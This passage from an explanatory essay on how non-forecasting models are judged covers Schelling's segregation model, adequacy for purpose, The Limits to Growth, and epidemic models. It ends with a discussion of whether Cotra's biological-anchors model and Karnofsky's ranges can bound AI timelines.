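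The same caution applies to the ten houses. The moves prove that the rules lead to a divided street from that starting arrangement. But a real street could divide for this reason only if people can have such mild preferences, act on them and get the houses they want, which we can't establish by moving more coins.

### Credible worlds

Sugden, an economic theorist, wanted to explain how people draw conclusions about real cities from the coins on Schelling's checkerboard. He thinks Schelling built an imaginary city to set alongside the real ones. It isn't a simplified city, because removing details from Norwich would never leave a grid of identical squares. If we find segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit, we reasonably expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden suggests that an imaginary city can support the same kind of inference if it is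 *credible*, meaning that it could be real given what we know about how events unfold.

His other example is George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, from 1970. Cars differ in quality, spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Each is worth its quality to its owner and half as much again to a buyer, but only the owner knows the quality. Suppose the price is $p$. Owners offer only cars worth $p$ or less, so the average quality on offer is $p/2$. Such a car is worth

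$$\frac{3}{2} \times \frac{p}{2} = \frac{3p}{4}$$

to a buyer, who therefore won't pay $p$. This holds at every price, so nobody sells a car, although every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If the owners were as ignorant as the buyers, they would accept half the maximum value for a car, buyers would pay up to three quarters of it, and trade would go ahead.

Real used cars do change hands, and no real buyer values every car at exactly 50 per cent more than its owner does. Sugden compares such invented details to those in a realistic novel. A novelist who needs a middle-aged Englishman can make him 48 and put him in Ipswich, and readers will accept him as long as he doesn't act out of character. Similarly, a model's assumptions should fit together. If its people are expert calculators in one place and follow crude rules of thumb in another, readers will suspect that the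 modeller chose the assumptions to get a particular result.

*Is credibility a guide to possibility?* (Sjölin Wirling, 2021) turns the comparison with novels into an objection. Novels can be coherent and absorbing while describing things that can't happen. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police arrest people for crimes that clairvoyants have foreseen. Readers of an early twentieth-century story about a machine that disturbed the ether had no reason at the time to find it incredible. If credibility only means coherence, a credible model may describe an impossible world.

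The obvious fix is to require readers to judge credibility using the right background knowledge, but Sjölin Wirling asks which knowledge that is. Knowing the laws of physics won't help much with the coins, because nobody doubted that physics allows mildly biased people to sort themselves into separate districts. The relevant limits are on how people behave, and social science has few laws that describe them. A well-confirmed theory of segregation can't supply the knowledge either, since people use such simple models largely because they lack one.

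This objection applies less to Sugden than the comparison with novels suggests. He also requires a model to cohere with what we know about real causes, and cites psychological and sociological evidence that many people have at least mild preferences of this kind. But then the evidence justifies the conclusion, and calling the model credible adds little. He also wants to conclude more than that the mechanism is possible. He thinks we have some reason to believe that real and imaginary cities share the same causes, since both have separate districts with boundaries that move over time. This similarity is only weak support, because migration and discriminatory lending can move boundaries too.

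### Refuting a claim that something must be so

Till Grüne-Yanoff, a philosopher of science, suggested a more limited lesson. People may believe that segregation can only result from racist preferences. If the model describes a relevant possibility in which mild preferences are enough, it should lower their confidence in that belief, even if no real city ever worked this way. On this account, people can learn something about the world from a model that doesn't resemble any particular part of it.

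Roberto Fumagalli, another philosopher, argues that defenders of such minimal models overstate how much we can learn from them, and haven't explained which of a model's features we are supposed to learn from. The reply to Fumagalli depends on what the model is meant to refute. For example, the argument "this city is divided, so most of its residents must want it divided" treats the conclusion as following from the pattern alone. One consistent example is enough to show that it doesn't follow, and the ten houses provide it.

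The claim "in cities of human beings, only strong prejudice produces segregation" is about the world, so a consistent example alone can't refute it. Someone also has to show that human beings could live as the example describes. Sjölin Wirling makes a related point about the kind of possibility involved. Showing that faster-than-light travel is possible under other laws of nature doesn't refute the claim that our laws forbid it.

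So Fumagalli's complaint counts against the larger lesson much more than against the smaller one. The smaller lesson matters because people often do infer intentions from large-scale patterns, but it matters only as long as somebody is tempted by that bad argument.

### Does anything go?

If a how-possibly explanation needs only to be possible, almost any model may provide one. The problem is worse if "possible" means epistemically possible because, as Verreault-Julien points out, the less we know, the fewer explanations we can rule out. A passer-by could have named more epistemically possible causes of the vaccine clots than the haematologist could, so if possibility alone gave an explanation value, knowing less would be scientifically useful.

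Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien proposed a way to assess these explanations in 2021. Modellers should first say whether they are claiming an epistemic or an objective possibility, since each needs its own kind of evidence. To support an epistemic possibility, they must show that existing knowledge, preferably expert knowledge, doesn't rule out the explanation. The claim that the world allows it, which is an objective possibility, needs separate support. On this view, some disputes about economic models are about which claim the model was meant to support.

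Explanations also differ in which part is merely possible. A biologist might start from known causes and derive an animal that never existed, while a historian might start from a known event and guess at its cause. Or both the causes and the outcome may be real, with only the link between them in doubt. Verreault-Julien finds this last case in Schelling's model. Residents may have mild preferences and the city may be divided, but those preferences may not have caused the division.

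The proposal rules out a vague appeal to "possibility", but it leaves open how much any given possibility is worth. Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott think philosophers have given economic models too much credit. They argue that these models don't explain, and that the sense of insight people get from them isn't evidence that they do. A model may suggest a causal hypothesis, which people then have to test in each setting. When American officials designed auctions for radio frequencies in the 1990s, theory supplied ideas, but the designers relied heavily on experiments to find out which combinations of rules would work.

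This is close to Hodges's view that a bad model can suggest but can't reveal. It is a good objection to anyone who takes the coins as an explanation of a real city. It doesn't affect the refutation of the bad argument from pattern to motive, because that refutation needs no test in a real setting. The sceptics have a stronger case against claims about objective possibility, since the evidence for those usually comes from outside the model, as it did for Turing's and Maxwell's models.

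### Models that nobody can see into

A reader can follow every move on the ten-house street, but people often can't tell why a large simulation or a neural network produced its result. They may not know, then, whether the result reflects the proposed cause or a fault in the program. In the chapter of *Modeling the Possible* on this problem, Verreault-Julien describes an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but was actually responding to the snow behind the wolves.

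His main example concerns why tigers are orange when green fur would hide them better in a forest. Researchers timed how long people took to find coloured targets in simulated forest and semi-desert scenes, some of which were altered to show what an animal with red-green colour blindness would see. Computer displays can produce 16,777,216 colours, too many to test on people, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate detection times for the rest. Orange looks green to most mammals, including the tiger's prey, so evolution may have favoured orange fur because it hides tigers well from them.

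Verreault-Julien describes three ways such an explanation can be valuable even though the process behind it is opaque. People may understand what the algorithm does without being able to follow each calculation. The process may be opaque with respect to one kind of possibility but not another. Or the explanation may be promising enough to deserve further work despite its weak support.

The first applies reasonably well to the tigers. Only the colour of the target changed between images of the same scene, which makes the problem fairly simple, and the researchers' estimates agreed with new tests of 25 colours on people. This supports the claim about which colours are hard to see, but not yet the one about evolution, which also requires that better-hidden tigers left more offspring. Deserving further work is a much weaker merit, because it justifies the next experiment but gives no reason to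 believe the explanation in the meantime.

### When should a possibility result change someone's mind?

A small calculation shows how a possibility result can affect beliefs about a real city. Suppose a newcomer sees that a city is divided and considers two explanations, strong prejudice and mild preferences. Before seeing the division, she thought them equally likely. She also thinks that strong prejudice divides a city nine times out of ten. Let $m$ be the chance, in her opinion, that mild preferences would divide it. The probability that she should now give to strong prejudice is

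$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + m}$$

| Chance that mild preferences divide a city ($m$) | Probability of strong prejudice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% |

If the newcomer thought that mild preferences could never divide a city and then learns that they could, but only very rarely, her confidence that they won't divide a city falls from 100 to 99 per cent. Losing that false certainty matters to a philosopher but hardly to a housing official. If she instead learns that mild preferences would usually divide a city, her confidence falls much further. Learning only that an outcome is possible should therefore have little effect on what people believe about an actual case. They also need to know how easily the outcome arises.

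A result can change her mind only if it contradicts a view she holds. Someone who already put $m$ at 60 per cent learns nothing from the coins. This preserves part of Dray's original idea, that a how-possibly explanation answers a particular puzzlement. The possibility must also be of the kind her view denies. If she thinks that only strong prejudice divides real cities, telling her that coins on a grid can separate without it won't change her mind.

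She then needs evidence from outside the model that its assumptions could all hold at once in a real city. Surveys might show that many people are content with mixed streets, but that isn't enough if those people can't afford to move. Which similarities between the model and the city matter depends on the question. Sjölin Wirling gives the example of a mare that has jumped a 1.3-metre fence and has had foals. Her jump is good evidence that a similar stallion could clear the fence, but her foals are no evidence that he could give birth. For the question of whether a city could divide, the checkerboard's shape may not matter, but every coin's freedom to move probably does.

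The result should also hold when the parts of the model that nobody has evidence for are changed. The newcomer can reasonably raise $m$ if the coins separate on triangles as well as squares, and with other rules for choosing a new home, but she should raise it very little if they separate only under one arbitrary rule. She can't read $m$ off the share of runs that end in separation, any more than the airport family could read off their chance of being late.

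Even with a high $m$, she wouldn't know what divided this city. The calculation leaves out covenants, lenders and incomes, and adding them would lower the probability of both explanations she started with. To choose among the causes, she needs facts that would differ depending on the cause, such as whether families moved when the mix of their neighbours changed, or whether equally rich black and white buyers could get the same loans.

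## How can a model that makes no forecast be judged a failure?

Schelling's coin model of segregation can't show what divided Chicago, but few people count that against it, because Schelling needed only to show that mild preferences could divide a city. It seems fair to judge any model by the purpose its maker gave it. This standard is lenient if modellers can choose the purpose after seeing the results, but if they state it beforehand, a model can fail in many ways without making a forecast.

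### A wrong temperature and a good explanation

Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, describe a climate model that gets a number badly wrong and still succeeds. Each square metre that faces the Sun receives $S_0 = 1{,}368$ watts. The Earth, with radius $R$, intercepts a disc of sunlight of area $\pi R^2$, reflects a fraction $\alpha$ of it and absorbs the rest. It radiates heat from its whole surface, $4\pi R^2$, at a rate of $\sigma T^4$ per square metre, where $T$ is the temperature in kelvin and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. If the energy coming in equals the energy going out, then

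$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi R^2 S_0 = 4\pi R^2 \sigma T^4, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \left(\frac{(1-\alpha)S_0}{4\sigma}\right)^{1/4}$$

With $\alpha$ at about 0.3, this gives 255 kelvin, or −18°C. That is well below the real average of about 15°C, mainly because the model leaves out the heat that the atmosphere traps.

But the model's purpose is to explain why the Earth has a steady temperature instead of heating up without limit. When a surface's absolute temperature rises by 1 per cent, it radiates about 4 per cent more heat, so the extra warmth escapes. This explanation would fail if, for instance, most of the Earth's surface heat came from its interior. In fact the planet absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface, and receives less than 0.1 watts per square metre from below.

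### Adequacy for purpose

Here Winsberg and Harvard apply the standard of *adequacy for purpose*, which the philosopher Wendy Parker worked out in detail in 2020. A model is adequate if a certain kind of user, applying it in a certain way and in certain circumstances, is very likely to achieve a stated purpose. Success on a single occasion is a weaker standard, which a lucky guess about one day's weather can meet without giving any reason to rely on the model tomorrow. Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2024) mentions rivals to adequacy for purpose, such as accurate and comprehensive representation or similarity in relevant respects.

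A model can fail even if it represents its target well. Vibrations in a room may disturb a delicate physical model. A set of equations may be too complicated for its users to find the explanation in it. A forecasting program may magnify the usual errors in measuring its starting conditions, although it would work well with better measurements.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues modelled the Rhine delta to screen and rank water policies up to 2100, during a five-year planning programme. They needed a model fast enough to try many policies and simple enough to discuss with the people affected. They couldn't wait until 2100 to test it, so they checked whether its water levels for important lakes in past years were on the right side of the levels at which damage begins. They also asked experts whether its response to changes in the dikes was plausible. This second check is weaker because the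 experts may share the modellers' mistakes.

A model can be adequate for one purpose but not for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

One objection is that applying this standard can require knowledge nobody has. For example, nobody can yet tell whether a climate model will project the next century's warming to within a stated margin. The philosopher Joel Katzav suggested asking instead whether the model's results are real possibilities. Parker replied that revealing possibilities is also a purpose, and an easier one to meet. That reply is reasonable, provided that modellers who adopt the easier purpose also give up the conclusions that depended on meeting the harder one.

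### Why a match with data isn't enough

Modellers often call a program "verified" or "validated" once its output matches observations. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. We can prove a result in mathematics because everything relevant is stated, but natural systems are *open*, which means that results also depend on things the modeller has measured incompletely or left out. A groundwater model, for example, needs the properties of rock sampled in only a few places. An error in any of these inputs may make its output wrong, and even when the output is right, two errors may have cancelled out or a different model may fit equally well.

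A textbook case shows how serious this can be. Suppose rain soaks into level ground between two parallel ditches a distance $L$ apart. At a distance $x$ from one ditch, the height $h$ of the water table above the solid rock below is given by

$$h^2 = h_0^2 + \frac{w}{K}\,x(L-x)$$

where $h_0$ is the height at the ditches, $w$ is the rate at which rain reaches the water table and $K$ measures how easily water moves through the ground. Only the ratio $w/K$ appears. If one modeller doubles both numbers, the new model matches every well as exactly as the old one did, but its water moves twice as fast. One model might have a leak of waste reach a ditch in 100 years and the other in 50. Either will do for drawing a map of the water table, but the wells can't show which one to trust about the waste.

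Oreskes and her co-authors were writing when US agencies wanted validated models for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Some hydrologists "verified" their models on data they had set aside, but Oreskes's group pointed out that the models almost always needed more adjusting to fit those data. They called the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy". They accepted that many varied observations can support a model, though only partly, and concluded that models are mainly *heuristic*, meaning useful as aids to thinking.

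Their warning about the word "verified" is right, but their conclusion about the value of models is too sweeping. Nobody has verified a weather model in their sense either, but forecasters can check whether it rains on 70 per cent of the days they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. "Heuristic" is also too vague a standard for judging when a model has failed. The adequacy view is more useful here because it replaces the question of whether a model is true with a claim people can often test, such as that the model is good enough for mapping the water table.

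### Seven purposes and their risks

In 2019 Bruce Edmonds and other builders of social simulations set out seven purposes for modelling, each with its own risks. They complained that many papers leave the purpose unclear, so a model can partly succeed at several purposes without being adequate for any.

Three of the seven purposes tie a model closely to evidence. One risk with *prediction* is that nobody knows the conditions under which the model works. With *explanation*, the model's fit to the evidence may depend on special settings or on an assumption hidden in the code, and another mechanism may also fit. Edmonds and his co-authors recommend trying to reproduce several patterns at once, usually three to five, because a single pattern such as a cycle is easy to generate. A *description* records a particular case. One recorded how staff at a British water company's pumping station dealt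 with crises. Readers go wrong if they assume a description applies elsewhere.

The other four don't directly concern observations. *Theoretical exposition* works out what a set of mechanisms does in general, and its main risks are bugs and untested settings. An *illustration* makes an idea clear with one example, which people may then mistake for evidence about the world. An *analogy* gives people a way to think about something. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which simple strategies played a game of cooperation and betrayal, changed how people thought about truces in the trenches of the First World War, although Axelrod hadn't matched the model to any measurements of those truces.

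The last purpose is *social learning*, in which people build a model together to understand one another better. In northern Thailand, herders and forest officials built a model of grazing land together, although some of those involved had at first refused to meet the herders. The project led to a joint experiment on new pastures. Such a project fails if people don't take part or if the most powerful take it over. Even a successful one can leave participants trusting the model too much as a description of the land.

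Like Hodges, the group insists that modellers justify a model separately for each purpose they claim for it. French farmers in the Cévennes learned about pine trees spreading into their pastures through a role-playing game based on a simulation. They then asked to use the simulation to plan how to manage the land. The modellers built a new version with a more detailed map, because the old one had only needed to support a game. Some earlier work can carry over, since code already checked for bugs doesn't need checking again unless it changes. But evidence that players learned from a game doesn't show that the model can predict where the pines will spread.

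### What would count as failure?

The table applies the same idea to seven purposes that people often claim for models that don't forecast.

| Purpose | The model succeeds if | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The causes in the model were at work in the target, and changing them would have changed the outcome | The causes were absent, or the fit disappears when someone slightly changes an arbitrary setting |
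| Possibility | Its assumptions could all hold together, in the sense of "possible" that the modeller claims | An assumption conflicts with known facts, or nobody had doubted the possibility |
| Exploration | It leads to a target, a test or a question worth pursuing | People keep producing variants, but none of them suggests anything to check |
| Bounding | The truth lies inside the range, and the range is narrow enough to rule something out | The truth lies outside the range, or the range excludes nothing anyone believed |
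| Guiding measurement | Measuring what it picks out improves estimates or decisions more than measuring something else would | The new data make no difference, or a quantity missing from the model turns out to matter more |
| Revealing dynamics | The behaviour comes from the mechanism and survives changes to incidental details | The behaviour comes from a bug, an arbitrary rule or the way the computer does the calculation |
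| Communication | The audience learns something true and knows where it stops applying | The audience remembers invented numbers as facts or forecasts |

Some of these failures are easy to demonstrate. Suppose a population, measured as a fraction $x$ of what its habitat can support, follows $dx/dt = x(1-x)$, with time in years. Starting from a half, it rises smoothly towards 1 and levels off. But if a programmer advances the simulation 2.5 years at a time, the population jumps to 1.125, drops to 0.77 and eventually settles into endless swings between about 0.54 and 1.22. Someone might publish these swings as a surprising discovery about populations, but running the program with shorter steps makes them vanish, which reveals the mistake without any need to test a forecast.

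The bounding row is harder to apply when the range is for a probability. If someone puts the chance of a flood this year between 5 and 20 per cent, neither a flood nor a year without one shows that the range was wrong. Testing the range takes many similar cases or an independent argument.

Modellers skip the test most often when a model's purpose is communication, although the test can be as simple as asking readers what they learned. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, simple models showed that lowering the reproduction number would "flatten the curve" of infections. *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* notes that these models could not show how far social distancing would lower that number. A reader who thought the models had measured the effect of distancing had therefore learned something false, even though the models were correct.

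### Calling a failed forecast an illustration

The table does not stop a modeller from waiting for the outcome and then picking the most convenient row. Suppose twenty modellers each forecast the year of some event, and four are right. If the other sixteen then say their dates were only illustrations, the record will show four forecasts, all correct, and readers can no longer tell whether anybody had a method that works.

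Changing a model's purpose can be honest. Turing proposed his mechanism to explain how embryos take shape, but the best evidence for it came from the way fish repair their stripes, and biologists ran new experiments to support the new use. A change is suspicious when the modeller keeps the benefits of the old purpose. If a ministry spent money because a model gave a date, a modeller who later calls the model an illustration is also admitting that the date never supported the spending.

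The best evidence of a model's purpose is what people said about it before the outcome was known. A disclaimer counts, but so do the summary, the advice and any interviews in which the modeller used the numbers. Another test is whether the modeller would have claimed credit if the forecast had come true. If so, they should also accept the failure.

A *conditional* forecast describes what will happen if certain conditions hold. If they don't hold, the forecast hasn't been tested, so it shouldn't be called false. But the modeller should have stated the conditions in advance and precisely enough for someone else to tell whether they held.

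### The Limits to Growth

People have asked these questions about *The Limits to Growth* for more than fifty years. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it in 1972 for the Club of Rome, a group of business people, scientists and officials. Their computer model, World3, simulated population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. In its standard run, extracting resources takes so much capital that too little is left for industry. Industry declines, food production falls with it, and then population falls. In a run with twice the non-renewable resources, industry grows for longer and pollution causes the collapse instead.

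*The Limits to Growth* said that its graphs were "not exact predictions" of the variables in any particular year, and showed only the system's "behavioural tendencies". But it also described the model as already of some use to decision-makers. It concluded that if growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, most probably followed by a sudden, uncontrollable decline. That is a conditional forecast, though not a precise one. The book also predicted a population of about 7 billion by around 2000, unless deaths rose sharply. The actual number was about 6.1 billion.

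Many readers took much more from it than that. One table listed how long known reserves of each resource would last if use kept growing. If reserves would last $s$ years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate $r$ per year, they last

$$t = \frac{\ln(rs+1)}{r}$$

years. For oil, $s$ was 31 and $r$ was 3.9 per cent, which gives 20 years. With five times the reserves, the answer is only 50 years, and this was the point of the calculation. The authors warned that more complicated factors would determine how much was really available. Critics nevertheless cited the table as a failed prediction that oil would run out by 1992 and gold by 1981.

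Other critics had better arguments. Economists objected that World3 had no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to use less, recycle it and look for substitutes. In 1973 researchers at the University of Sussex added steady technical progress to parts of the model that lacked it, and this postponed the collapse indefinitely. The conclusion therefore depended on how fast technology improves and for how long, which neither group had learned from the model. The Sussex team assumed the progress, just as Meadows and her colleagues had assumed the limits, so the Sussex result doesn't show that a real collapse is impossible.

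Later comparisons with data seem more favourable to the book. In 2008 Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, found that thirty years of data matched the standard run fairly well, and better than they matched a run with more technology or one with deliberate limits on growth. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four runs. The two that matched best were one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a much gentler decline.

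As with the two groundwater models, the data so far fit very different futures. Most of the comparison covers a period of growth, when extending the trends of 1970 would also have worked reasonably well. A fair test would measure how much World3 improves on such an extension, as Meese and Rogoff did when they compared exchange-rate models with a random walk. World3's distinctive claim is about the turn from growth to decline, and a good match before the turn gives it little support.

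Edmonds and his co-authors treat *The Limits to Growth* as an illustration that people mistook for a prediction, which is partly fair. Its model, World3, illustrates how growth can overshoot a limit when people respond late, and it does so even though gold didn't run out in 1981. But the book also claimed that decline was the most probable result of continued growth. That claim went beyond illustration and needed evidence about resources and technology that the authors didn't have. The book's disclaimer doesn't cover the claim, because it applies only to exact values in particular years.

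### When other people make the decision

*The Limits to Growth* was meant to get governments to act, which raises the question of what modellers owe to people who may use their results. In a 2022 article, Winsberg and Harvard argued that modellers have a moral duty to make a model's purpose clear and to keep assessing whether the model is adequate for it. Their later book distinguishes *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false conclusion, from *representational risk*, the risk of building a model in a way that doesn't suit its purpose. An unsuitable model can do harm even if every number it gives is right.

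Winsberg and Harvard's main example uses a model closely related to the epidemic equations of Kermack and McKendrick. In April 2020 the biologist Carl Bergstrom argued on Twitter that a 30-day lockdown around the peak of an epidemic would cut the share of people infected from 90 to 70 per cent. For India, with a fatality rate of 2 per cent, he estimated that this would save more than 5 million lives. In a newspaper article less than two weeks later, he and the biostatistician Natalie Dean used fatality rates of 0.5 to 1 per cent, which would reduce that estimate to between about 1 and 3 million. Winsberg and Harvard accept that such equations explain why infections continue after a population reaches herd immunity, but deny that the equations can support precise claims about a lockdown in a real country. Even a perfect estimate of infections would be inadequate for someone who also wanted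 to weigh hunger and lost schooling.

Winsberg and Harvard also point out that no country had an epidemic like the one the equations describe. This counts less against the equations than it seems to, because people everywhere changed their behaviour. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* describes projections that their makers don't expect to come true, since they show what would happen if nobody reacted. Critics can still check such a projection by looking at how infections grew before people reacted, or at whether waves of infection also end early for other reasons. The second check is harder for simple epidemic models to pass, because they leave out much of what makes respiratory infections come in waves.

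Some philosophers think it can count in a model's favour if an alarming result gets people to protect themselves. Winsberg and Harvard disagree, because protective measures have downsides, and decision-makers need the model to help them judge whether the measures are worth it. A modeller who builds in the worst case to get a lockdown has already made that judgement for everyone else. The practice also makes later models harder to believe. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* reports that two influential models greatly exaggerated deaths and hospital admissions, and that some critics thought the modellers' handling of uncertainty was the worst failing.

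A model with a clearly stated purpose can still fail if the purpose is the wrong one. Cartwright and Ray (2023), in *Modelling Objectively*, give the example of the Vajont Dam in the Italian Alps. Its engineers had a clear purpose for their models, which was mainly to find out whether the dam would withstand landslides. The dam survived a landslide into its reservoir in 1963, but the landslide sent a wave over the top that killed more than 2,000 people in the valley. Cartwright and Ray conclude that modellers also have a duty to find the right purpose, which in this case included the safety of the people living nearby.

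Modellers can't always know who will use their work. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that when different people produce and use data, adequacy for purpose may no longer be a good way to evaluate the result. *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* recommends that modellers and decision-makers ideally agree at the start on what is needed and possible. When they can't meet, the modeller can at least list the uses that the model doesn't support, and whoever puts it to a new use has to test it for that use.

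### Results that hold only inside the model

Erica Thompson, who studies how people use mathematical models in decisions, calls the place where a model's assumptions are all true *model land*. Results there can be exact and still be misleading about the world. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If prices followed the usual bell curve, nobody should expect to see even one such day in the lifetime of the universe, so these moves were evidently more common in the market than in model land.

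Thompson describes two ways to check a model against the world. One is to compare its output repeatedly with data not used to build it, as weather forecasters do. The other is to rely on expert judgement about how the model differs from the world, which is often the only option when conditions are new or the event happens once. Judgement is less reliable, because experts who have worked with a model for years may come to see the world as the model represents it. Thompson therefore favours consulting people with different backgrounds and using different kinds of model. This helps only to the extent that the people and models are wrong in different ways.

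The airport family's simulated trip took longer than 75 minutes in about 16 runs out of 100, which is also a result in model land. Suppose they trust their ranges but think there is a one in ten chance that something the formula leaves out, such as a closed motorway, will make the trip longer than 75 minutes. Their overall chance of a trip that long is then about 24 per cent. They have to estimate the one in ten from what they know about the road, because the simulation contains no information about such events.

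## Can a model bound AI timelines without dating them?

The airport family can say that the drive will take at least 39 minutes, even though they can't say how likely the motorway is to be closed. If the speed limits are 110 kilometres per hour on the motorway and 50 in town, a driver who keeps to them needs 27 minutes on the motorway and 12 in town. The calculation leaves out rain, traffic lights and roadworks, but all of those make the trip longer. The family can't set a maximum in the same way, because the slowest combination in their ranges takes 93 minutes and a closure would add to that.

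The 39 minutes is a *bound*, a claim that the outcome is above or below some value, or within a range. Similarly, some people defend models of when advanced AI will arrive by arguing that these models can show which beliefs about the date are unreasonable, even though they can't give the date.

### What a bound needs

A bound that rules anything out is a prediction, though a loose one. The family is wrong if a law-abiding driver arrives in 35 minutes. So whoever states a bound needs a reason to think that the omitted factors are small, or that they all push the outcome away from the bound. In the second case their size doesn't matter, so even a very crude model can give a sound bound.

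An argument from assumptions deliberately unfavourable to its conclusion works this way. Hodges's example was rejecting a weapon because it fails even in JANUS, a simulation less demanding than real combat. But the argument works only if all the assumptions that matter are unfavourable. If the family assume terrible traffic but instant parking, they haven't shown that they will catch their plane.

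A collection of model runs usually supports a weaker claim than a bound. In 2007 the climate scientist David Stainforth and his co-authors argued that a set of climate runs may show only what we can't rule out. Suppose the runs give between 2 and 5 degrees of warming, and nobody has grounds to dismiss any of them. Then we can't rule out 5 degrees, but 6 may also be possible, because all the models could lack the same process.

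Ranges for a probability, such as the chance of a flood, are even harder to check because no single outcome can contradict them. For an event that happens at most once, we can only examine the reasons for the range, including whether the assumptions meant to be unfavourable really were.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The main example in AI began as a forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report on the arrival of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when somebody could afford enough computation to train such a system. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, later published a guide to her method.

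The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ of them. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would need, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide and made several estimates, the "anchors".

Her main anchors start from an estimate that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. She allowed an artificial system ten times that, in case it was less efficient, and used the record of past AI systems to estimate how much training a network of that size would need. This estimate depends heavily on the *horizon*, roughly how long the system must wait to learn whether it has done well. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander compares playing a slot machine, where the result comes in a second, with starting a company, where it may take ten years.

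| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about as much computation as one brain performs while growing up | $10^{28}$ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within about 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ |
| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and waits years for feedback | $10^{33}$ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network waits between 17 minutes and 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ |
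| Long horizon | A brain-sized network waits between 12 days and 32 years | $10^{37}$ |
| Evolution | It takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ |

The evolution figure multiplies $10^{16}$ seconds by $10^{20}$ animals by $10^5$ FLOP per second per animal, which treats every animal as a tiny worm. Cotra gave the three horizon anchors a combined weight of 65 per cent, the genome and evolution anchors 10 per cent each, and the lifetime anchor 5 per cent. She kept the last 10 per cent for the chance that all six were much too low.

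The other half of the model estimates what people can afford. It uses *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms:

$$E = S \times h \times a$$

Here $S$ is the money spent on the largest training run, $h$ is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and $a$ is how much more each FLOP achieves than it did in 2020. In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Spending would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.

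By 2050, then, prices have halved twelve times, which multiplies $h$ by about 4,000. Algorithms improve by about the same factor if they double in efficiency every two and a half years. If the American economy grows by 3 per cent a year, 1 per cent of it will be about $500 billion, so

$$E \approx (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (4{,}000 \times 10^{17}) \times 4{,}000 = 8 \times 10^{35}$$

That is enough for the medium-horizon anchor but not for the long one. With the uncertainty in each anchor included, the model gave a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Conservative assumptions moved the median to 2090, and aggressive ones moved it to 2040.

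In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that announced the work, Cotra called her estimates "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the main graphs in isolation. According to the report, the model directly estimates when the computation will be affordable, not when transformative AI will arrive. She expected its probabilities to be too high in the near term, because a shortage of data or slow safety testing could cause delays, and too low in the long term, because by then people would probably have found another way to build transformative AI. If both expectations are right, the model gives an upper bound on the probability for early years and a lower bound for later ones. But she also advised readers to treat its output as a "rough central estimate", and most people remember the 2050 figure.

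### Karnofsky's ranges

Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made the case for bounding in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's model. It assumes that people will build transformative AI in one giant training run, which he thought unlikely, and that computation is the only serious obstacle. He contrasted it with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature. Because Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, he didn't think it could identify the most likely year.

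He thought it could still limit what a reasonable person might believe:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

He argued that by 2060, according to Cotra's projections, people could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, with networks ten times the size of a brain. They would also have had forty years to solve the problems that the model ignores. By 2100 they could afford to repeat all the computation in the history of animal life. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of the report for general readers, he called this last amount of computation a very conservative standard, since machine learning improves a system much faster than natural selection does.

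This argument supports the lower ends of the ranges by making unfavourable assumptions. If even a wasteful method becomes affordable by 2060, finding a cheaper one will only bring the date forward. But the argument also makes one favourable assumption, that the wasteful method will work.

The upper ends have much less support. Karnofsky set the limit at 75 per cent for 2060 and 90 per cent for 2100 because great confidence about events so far away seemed unwarranted. That is sensible, but it does not depend on the anchors model. He did use the model for 2036, writing that if long-horizon tasks turned out to matter, it was hard to see how there could be enough computation by then. He added that fifteen years might be too short to assemble the training data, and that he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different approach to AI in that time.

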